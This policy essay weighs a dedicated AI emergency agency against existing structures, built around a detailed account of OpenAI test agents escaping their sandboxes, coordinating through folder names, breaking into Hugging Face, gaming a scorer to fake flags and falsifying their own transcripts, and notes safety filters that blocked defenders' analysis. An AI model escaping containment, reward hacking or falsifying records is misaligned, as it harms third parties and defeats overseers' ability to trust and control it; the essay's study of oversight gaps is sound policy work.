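# Whether to create a dedicated AI emergency body or embed AI in existing structures

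## What an AI emergency asks of a government, and who would respond now

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or is about to, on a scale or at a speed that routine regulation and the developer's own precautions cannot handle. Someone might use a model to design a biological weapon. A foreign state might steal a model and use it to attack a power grid. Or a system might act outside human direction while its operators cannot readily stop it, which researchers call loss of control. Lesser harms and near misses count as AI incidents. Large governments already have bodies that deal with disasters, cyberattacks and threats to national security, most of which predate these AI systems. Officials, legislators and researchers disagree about whether those bodies should also handle AI emergencies or whether a new one is needed.

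The best documented case to reason from is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype for internal research, could hack. It ran many copies of each as agents, programs that plan and act on a computer by themselves, and gave them problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each problem asks an agent to attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It relied on sandboxes, sealed-off virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

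The sandboxes failed on both counts. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped on 8 July by reaching the public internet through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. They also used the server as a message board by writing notes in its folder names. Users of Hugging Face, the leading public store of AI models and datasets, had left credentials exposed online, and on 10 July one agent found 14 of them. Over the next three days agents used these credentials and flaws they discovered in the platform to run code on 41 of its servers, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and download four private code repositories. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

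Hugging Face's staff were the first to notice the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how AI-assisted monitoring flagged it and how staff then shut the attackers out, replaced the affected credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model it was or whose.

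OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to a different problem, that agents were now attacking its research computers. While investigating that on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigators had an OpenAI server name in their evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters story whose sources say OpenAI worked out its role earlier, after reading the 16 July post, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI called about the attack. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew of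 the attack before OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it, and let the tests resume on 7 July, a day before the escape. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July alarm did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

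Government became involved late and played a peripheral role. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official told Reuters that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August and other states made requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bills in Congress followed. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists its outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research organisations, Hugging Face and the maker of the package server as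 partners, but no government agency.

### Six jobs

The two companies did nearly everything in this incident, so it is a fair guide to the tasks an AI emergency involves. Someone has to receive the warning, diagnose the cause, decide who leads, order containment, coordinate the agencies and firms involved, and inform the public. A capable and willing company can do much of this alone by monitoring its own systems, shutting down its own models and disclosing what happened. A government is needed for the rest, and for all of these tasks when the company is unwilling to act or unaware of the problem.

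Warnings are the clearest case of unawareness. By 16 July at the latest, law enforcement had a report of an AI-driven break-in whose source was unknown. OpenAI's logs contained the missing information, but nobody at OpenAI had recognized it. The two companies made the connection within a day of comparing credentials. A public body that took reports from both victims and developers might have made it sooner, but only if OpenAI had reported its compromised server on 5 July, which no federal rule required. A common reporting point doesn't help much when a developer hasn't noticed its own incident.

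Diagnosis turned out to be harder than detection. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and worked out how the attackers got in from more than 17,000 recorded events. Explaining why they had tried took until late August and required access to the agents' recorded reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

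OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, largely with the help of AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had worked out how to generate any flag within hours of finding the message board, whereas early accounts said that they were stealing an answer key. Many of the agents had drawn impossible tasks, and they assumed in their reasoning that OpenAI's scoring program would check whether they had captured the flag by the intended route, which it did not. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face,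 mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on such records in a hurry.

For a government, the terms of that investigation matter as much as its findings. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers or the company's handling of the affair. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. In the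 week after OpenAI's disclosure, before METR's own report came out, METR urged companies to log such incidents and open the worst to independent inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Unlike an invited investigator, a government could make access compulsory.

OpenAI contained the prototype by itself, in stages. It began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alarm of 19 July and blocked the test entirely on the 20th. It reported that the prototype's whole model family was shut down by the 23rd, stopped all training and use of the prototype on the 25th, and found and shut down one more copy on the 29th. Ten days is a long time when the agents had gone from a single Hugging Face server to several clusters in under 13 hours. Still, every copy ran on computers OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI wanted to shut them down.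 Neither condition will always hold. The on-call advice of 27 June shows that a company can look at a real warning and decide to carry on. Only an emergency order, a binding government instruction to restrict or shut down a model at once, could then overrule it. If thieves or the developer had already spread the model's files, an order to the developer would not be enough, and the government would have to reach whoever was running the copies.

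Even OpenAI had not fully settled who within the company should give such an order. Its new rules set out which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Earlier in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes that decision as formally the department's but in truth the outcome of a struggle for influence among people the president listens to.

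Coordination was manageable in July because few parties were involved. The agents had also used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and a user's account at another, unnamed company. OpenAI could contact the affected firms itself. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital. The developer would then be dealing with financial or health regulators, the police and perhaps foreign governments, none of which it has authority over.

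Both companies chose to inform the public, and did so quickly once they knew. But companies have reasons to delay or soften such news, and a government can require them to disclose it. A government can also tell people what to do when an attack affects many firms at once and no single company knows its full extent.

### Who would respond now

Most governments prepare for disasters on the all-hazards principle: they use one set of emergency structures for every kind of disaster, with annexes for what is specific to each. An earthquake and a pandemic need different experts, but both need a control room, a chain of command and someone to brief the press, and it makes little sense to build those twice. Within the common structure, a lead agency chosen according to the hazard directs or coordinates the response. In the United Kingdom, each major risk has a lead government department, and in a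 serious crisis ministers and officials meet in COBR, the committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR's membership depends on the emergency.

The United States divides the lead in a major cyber incident among three agencies. Under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016, the FBI investigates, identifies the attackers and tries to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps victims protect and restore their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) pulls together what the intelligence agencies know. For the most serious incidents, the three form a joint group. Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack* records that they did so in December 2020, after Russian intelligence reportedly hacked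 government and private networks.

July's break-in fits that division well from Hugging Face's side and badly from OpenAI's. Hugging Face faced a recognisable intrusion, and the usual steps of finding and closing the hole, changing the credentials and calling law enforcement worked, which is a point in favour of existing cyber plans. At OpenAI's end, the problem was a model and the way the company had trained it, rather than a criminal gang to pursue or a foreign service to watch. Dealing with a problem of that kind is not the main business of any of the three agencies.

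CISA also had little capacity to take on more work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that deep staff cuts had left companies unsure whom to share threat information with, and that the agency had played a secondary role in the response to new models' hacking abilities. In mid-July, the White House announced a group to help AI developers and operators of essential services share information on software flaws, so that they could find and fix them without duplicating effort. The announcement carried out an order that the president had given to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office. CISA is not among the agencies listed in Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group would be a useful channel in an emergency,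 but the announcement did not put it in charge of the response.

The American body closest to having the missing expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, the most capable of their time. Transformer judged in July that it had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, reported that it had since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research. It had an acting director and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics of that arrangement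 fear political interference with technical findings, while its defenders think it might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), dates from 2023 and tests advanced models for the UK government. In the week of OpenAI's admission, AISI disclosed that a model it was examining had tried to hack the institute's own test systems but did no damage, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. AISI could tell COBR what a misbehaving model was capable of, but like CAISI, it is a testing body and does not command emergency responses.

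On 4 October, President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that its heads include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted the next day that the president had not said what powers it would have. By November, the White House said that he had formally established it. If AI agents broke out of an American laboratory again, the FBI and CISA would know what to do for the victim, but it is much less clear who would take charge of the response at the laboratory.

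### Preparedness and the reporting gap

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, defines emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats from AI. Its approach is borrowed from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare for events whose form and timing they cannot predict. The paper examines how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three scenarios: a powerful AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's files, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

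The Hugging Face incident resembles the first of these but falls just short of it. Agents acted outside human direction for days, though OpenAI was able to stop them once it looked. The problem was detection, and governments depend heavily on private companies to report such events.

The US has little policy on this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. The White House went through the framework with the leading AI companies in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion over the rules. The White House has kept the text private, and those present could not scan or photograph it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the final copy contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models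 cause before their release. Sources also told Axios that they still did not know how to engage the government, who reviews the models, or exactly which models count. A White House official replied that work with industry on implementing the framework was continuing. In a letter on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish the document. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework provides a confidential channel for reports.

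The gap matters because the model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release, so checks before release could miss it. Covino and colleagues want the framework to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally. They found no federal requirement to report incidents involving models used this way. State laws in California, Illinois and New York require some reports, but the July incident probably fell below their thresholds, and even for incidents that meet them, a company must file little more than a summary. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Congress has passed no law that defines an incident, assigns responsibility for investigating it or sets a time limit.

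A reporting law would still leave open who receives the report and what that body may then do. The proposals fall into four positions:

- Create a new body, an agency, department or office whose main job is AI and which would lead or direct the response.
- Give new powers to an old body, for example by letting an existing department issue emergency orders to AI developers.
- Appoint a coordinator or a specialist team that brings the agencies together and leaves each its own powers.
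- Add AI to the existing emergency, cyber and national security plans, and to the duties of the people who already carry them out.

Several serious proposals combine these options. A government could write an AI annex to its cyber plan within months, name a coordinator to rehearse it, and wait to see how the rehearsals go before choosing between creating a new agency and strengthening an existing one.

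## The case for a new AI agency or department

Supporters of a dedicated body expect existing agencies to put their original work ahead of AI when they assign staff and money before an emergency. The FBI has criminals to catch, CISA has the country's essential networks to protect, and the intelligence agencies have foreign governments to watch. Any of them can turn to AI once an emergency starts, but the head of an agency whose main job is AI would have no older mission to favour before then.

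CAISI and AISI work on little besides AI, so the claim that no existing body has AI as its first duty is, taken literally, false. But neither can give orders in an emergency, and CAISI is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has traditionally worked on measurement and technical standards. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, describes precarious funding at CAISI in mid-2025 and NIST offices that were reportedly "crumbling". That fits the supporters' argument, since a new subject inside an old institute seems to have received few resources. However, a single mission has not given CAISI money or power, so a new department would need a law and a budget that supplied them.

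Supporters also want one official who can act quickly and answer for the result. When three agencies share the lead in a cyber incident, they first have to decide which of them is responsible for a misbehaving model. That delay matters because July's agents spread within hours. A single head could act without that discussion, and Congress would know whom to question afterwards. Much of this advantage is lost if someone else has to issue the order.

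Few specialists can examine a frontier model closely enough to explain what it did, and AI companies pay them far more than the civil service scale allows. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends special authority to hire such people and pay them competitively. It credits CAISI's model evaluations with earning companies' trust, and proposes building on CAISI's voluntary agreements with them to develop procedures for emergency access to models. Officials who test a company's models every few months know which engineer to call at night and can practice emergency procedures with the company.

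Close contact with AI firms causes problems when the same officials enforce the rules. *We need a Department of AI* (Yerbol Orynbayev, 2026) calls for civil servants who stay close to AI firms, in a department that would also audit and fine those firms. An engineer who suspects a containment failure will probably speak more freely to a testing partner than to someone who may fine the company, and officials who depend on a company's goodwill may be slow to shut its product down. American aviation separates these roles, with the National Transportation Safety Board investigating crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration enforcing the rules.

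July's events best support another claim, that prevention and response draw on the same knowledge. A tester who examines a model before release learns how it behaves when a task is impossible, how it reacts when it suspects a test, and whether to believe its account of its own actions. The outside investigators at OpenAI had six days to learn this about the agents there. Staff who had spent June testing the same models would have already known much of it. This is a good reason to keep testers and responders together, but a weaker reason to create an agency, because a government could also attach CAISI's testers to an existing emergency body.

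### Regulators and responders

Almost every proposal for a dedicated body describes a regulator with some emergency role. In ordinary times it would write rules, review models and collect reports, and in a crisis it could use that authority or information. An emergency response body would have staff on call to diagnose an event, warn the president, and direct or coordinate other agencies. Among the main American designs, only the FAS memo proposes a unit for that work, and the unit would have no command authority.

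The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have created a well-equipped regulator that was far from being an emergency responder. Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four other senators introduced the bill that December, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The president would have chosen the office's head, an Under Secretary with national security experience, subject to the Senate's consent. The Under Secretary could have hired and paid up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Eight departments and agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

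The office's main power was to prohibit the release of a model if its developer had not done enough to reduce the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks it posed. A review could take 90 days, and an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce another 90. The power applied when a developer wanted to give outsiders access to a model, but not when the developer was running it only on its own computers. The bill does not list responding to an event under way among the office's functions.

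A full department would be larger, but size alone would not equip it to respond to emergencies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, outlaw superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI development. Officials enforcing the ban would need to be able to find and stop a forbidden system, and the same skills would be useful in an emergency.

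Orynbayev, an economist and former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, argues for a department on economic grounds. He fears that another incident like July's could drive investors out of the companies on which American growth now depends, and he doubts that a lone "AI czar" in the White House could prevent it. He wants a department on the scale of Energy or Agriculture, with agencies of its own. It would set a framework for testing and launching models, audit developers, fine offenders and get draft legislation to Congress faster than happens now. These measures would make an emergency less likely, but he does not say who would run the response to one.

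The Federation of American Scientists proposes a centre called "CAISI+", which would grow out of CAISI and stay in the Commerce Department, with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put assessments into the President's Daily Brief, call emergency sessions of the council's senior committees, and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through protocols like those for terrorism.

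The director could convene the agencies within hours but could not tell them, or the company, what to do. The memo leaves a White House study to consider stronger powers, such as compulsory incident reports, subpoenas and guaranteed access to models. For government staff to run a company's model themselves, the centre would need a cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, tiny by industry standards, with security strong enough to keep out a hostile state. Without that security, the memo warns, holding a copy of the model would create an unacceptable risk of theft.

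The plan would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with CAISI's $10 million. It would take more than 18 months to reach full strength, and it suggests building the capacity to evaluate models before completing the capacity to respond to emergencies. The staffing breakdown assigns shares to technical research, security testing, policy and support, but has no separate share for emergency response, even though this design is the closest to a response body.

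### The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary

The main bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), revives the idea of an Under Secretary at Commerce. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. The text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's announcement, so the incident probably had little influence on it. By late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

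The bill applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it asks more of those with larger revenues and AI budgets. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the Under Secretary's duties. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment:

- Minimum requirements for the safety framework that each large developer must publish, covering how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its models' files from theft and responds to serious incidents.
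- Licensing and oversight of independent verification organisations, the private assessors that the very largest developers must retain. These rules would cover conflicts of interest, methods of assessment and the grounds for losing a licence.
- Criteria for deciding when a change to a model is big enough to require a new transparency report, and when a change to a framework is big enough that the developer must justify it publicly.

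The Under Secretary would also keep a public register of developers, receive their audit reports, and consider at least every two years whether to raise the thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers.

The most useful duty for emergencies is receiving reports. Developers would have to report any "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. The term covers theft of a model's files, loss of control, actual catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which the current voluntary framework may miss.

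*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical essay on the bill, points out that members of the public could also use the confidential reporting channel. But the sponsors dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an engineer who reported an incident that managers had played down could be fired for it. The Under Secretary also could not act alone on such a report, because only the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to restrict or suspend a model. The bill therefore gives up some of the speed that supporters expect from a single head.

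Six months is a tight schedule for an official who would be recruiting staff at the same time. The rules must go through notice and comment, which means that the office publishes drafts and considers objections before it issues final rules. Existing large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, so rules issued on time would leave them about six months to comply. Any delay would shorten that period, and a long one would leave developers writing frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements.

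Critics object that the FRONTIER Act barely creates the office it depends on. The Under Secretary appears in one line of the definitions, which says only that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint this official. None of the nine sections in the sponsors' summary sets up an office, authorises money for it or allows it to pay technical staff above the civil service scale. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes the sponsors' earlier version, which would have formally established CAISI in the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the Secretary. According to the critics, that version also authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, whereas the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

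Some of these omissions are easier to repair than others. Congress provides money through spending bills, separately from authorising it, and could fund this office the same way. The Secretary could probably lend the Under Secretary some of CAISI's staff. Higher pay is harder to arrange, because exceptions to the civil service scale generally need a basis in law, and the summary includes nothing like the 2024 bill's 50 exempt posts.

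A Secretary could fill the post in days, while Senate confirmation can take months. But an official who depends entirely on the Secretary would find it harder to give unwelcome advice, and might have less influence with the FBI or the Pentagon than one the Senate had confirmed. The definition also sets no qualifications for the post, although the 2024 bill required expertise in national security.

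Obernolte has another bill that avoids part of the problem by building on an existing office. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A text from the House Science Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. That deadline is plausible for writing an existing office into law, but much less so for building a new one.

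A revised FRONTIER Act text of November 2026 reportedly adds an Office of AI Security. This would address the most obvious complaint, because the Under Secretary would have an organisation to run and a successor would inherit it. It would address the other complaints only if the office also had funding, exceptions to the pay scale and the right to use CAISI's testers. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

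### Work between emergencies

A body built for emergencies needs work to do between them. Without it, good technical people will not stay long, and budget officials will ask what the body did with last year's money. It might lose so much staff and funding that it is useless when an emergency comes. Or it might keep itself busy by demanding reports that nobody reads and treating minor faults as national threats.

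Supporters reply that the staff would spend most of their time testing models. The Federation of American Scientists plan would assign 40–60% of them to evaluations and technical research, and another 25–35% to security work such as attacking models to find their weaknesses. New frontier models arrive often enough to keep them occupied. Under the plan, Congress would also have some protection against the centre inventing work for itself. The centre would initially be authorised for five years, the Government Accountability Office would review its effectiveness after three, and the National Academies would judge the quality of its science.

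Supporters also reply that the body would run exercises. Officials and a company could use material from July to rehearse the on-call decision of 27 June, or to try to trace an attack from one firm's records to another's. But supporters have written less about this part. The FAS memo calls for crisis-response protocols but sets no schedule for practising them, and the FRONTIER Act summary does not list exercises among the Under Secretary's duties.

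That omission matters because the proposed bodies that would regulate AI would be busy. An Under Secretary who has to issue three sets of rules within 180 days, license a new industry of assessors and read many audits will always have more pressing work than preparing for an emergency that may never come. Supporters of a new agency say that existing agencies put older missions ahead of AI. A new AI agency could likewise put rulemaking ahead of emergency work, unless the emergency work had its own staff and budget.

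### The July break-in with a dedicated body in place

If the FRONTIER Act's office had existed in July 2026, with a full staff, its response would have depended largely on whether OpenAI reported the incident early. The act would require developers to report loss of control, and the agents' takeover of the package server, which OpenAI found on 5 July, might well have qualified. But a company is unlikely to report a loss of control unless it believes one has occurred. If OpenAI had reported the takeover, officials who knew the models could have urged it to keep the tests switched off, and the escape on 8 July might not have happened. Without that report, the office would probably have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face around 16 July, when the worst was over. It could then have asked the few companies capable of building such agents to check their logs, and perhaps identified OpenAI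 a few days sooner. The 2024 office would have had no authority over an internal prototype. The FAS centre could have warned the president the day it heard. It also had the best plan for finding out what the prototype could do, but the plan depended on OpenAI agreeing to hand over a copy.

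## The case for new AI emergency powers held by an existing department

If the government can examine a model only with the developer's agreement, it has no sure way to stop that model when the developer refuses. Supporters of new emergency powers think Congress can close this gap without creating an agency. They would let an existing department, such as Homeland Security or Commerce, order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. Such a department already has lawyers, investigators and a secretary who can reach the president, so it could use the power soon after the law passed.

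Departments can already stretch some of their general powers to cover AI. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) surveyed these powers and concluded that, without a new law, agencies could use some immediately and others after writing new regulations. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried export controls, and the results make up much of the case for a power designed for AI emergencies.

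### The June shutdown

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* reports that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak.

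The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore applied to foreigners inside the United States as well, and Anthropic could not comply by blocking connections from other countries. It needed to know every user's nationality, but it had no reliable way to check that in real time for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the order took effect at once. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access, including any who might have helped to fix the fault.

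Negotiations took about two and a half weeks. Commerce first let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

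### The trouble with a borrowed power

The June order showed that the government could get a leading model switched off within hours. But restricting access by nationality did not match the danger, because Americans could use the jailbreak as easily as foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have fully obeyed the order while leaving the jailbreak available to every American user. Because it could not, customers with harmless uses lost the whole product. An official with a power written for AI could have ordered Anthropic to disable the affected capability until it had repaired the safeguard.

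The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreigners from every country. A deemed export also has to involve the "release" of technology. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's files or source code, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

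Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, so access gradually transfers the technology. According to the essay, this argument is probably not enough, because the deemed-export rule already exempts compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, finding the authority plausible but the facts unclear. One company sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic complied while disagreeing, but another developer could have used these doubts to seek a delay in court, which is a serious weakness in an emergency power.

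Commerce also reached its decision with few outside checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications but need not approve private letters of this kind. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the settlement produced no published standard for what triggered or ended the order. It warns that companies may admit fewer weaknesses if they fear that doing so will lead to a recall. Just Security argues that without broader safety regulation, Commerce may have no option but to issue more one-off private orders.

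Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The dispute in Congress is largely about what that process should be.

### The proposed emergency orders

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model and have CISA write the detailed rules. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

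The act would also require these companies to maintain a working means of stopping a model, cutting off its users or shutting it down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no existing law guarantees they can do so. A company that failed to maintain the switch could be fined up to $2 million a day. CISA would have to consider requiring milder options too, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which the June letter did not require.

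The FRONTIER Act gives a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. Three other proposals are less developed:

- The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which three House members released on 19 November. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" and strong due process.
- A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October. According to The Next Web, it would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model.
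- California's government recommended a state shutdown power on 18 November, in a report summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their own models.

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the official announcements for the SAFE AI Act and California, and press coverage for Anthropic's draft.

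| Proposal | Who issues the order | Whom they must consult | Trigger | Court's role | Penalty for defying an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence | A "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing | Federal appeals court in Washington can review the order if the company petitions within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
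| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Federal district court in Washington reviews final orders; before then, courts can hear only constitutional claims | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, also a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison |
| SAFE AI Act | Unspecified | Unspecified | A "serious and immediate danger" | Unspecified | Civil penalties, amount unspecified |
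| Anthropic's draft | The government, after going to court; department unspecified | Unspecified | An imminent catastrophic risk | Must be persuaded before the government can block a model | Unspecified |
| California's recommendations | The state; office unspecified | Unspecified | An emergency, not further defined | Unspecified | Unspecified |

A proposed California ballot initiative would instead give a new commission the power to issue emergency orders, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

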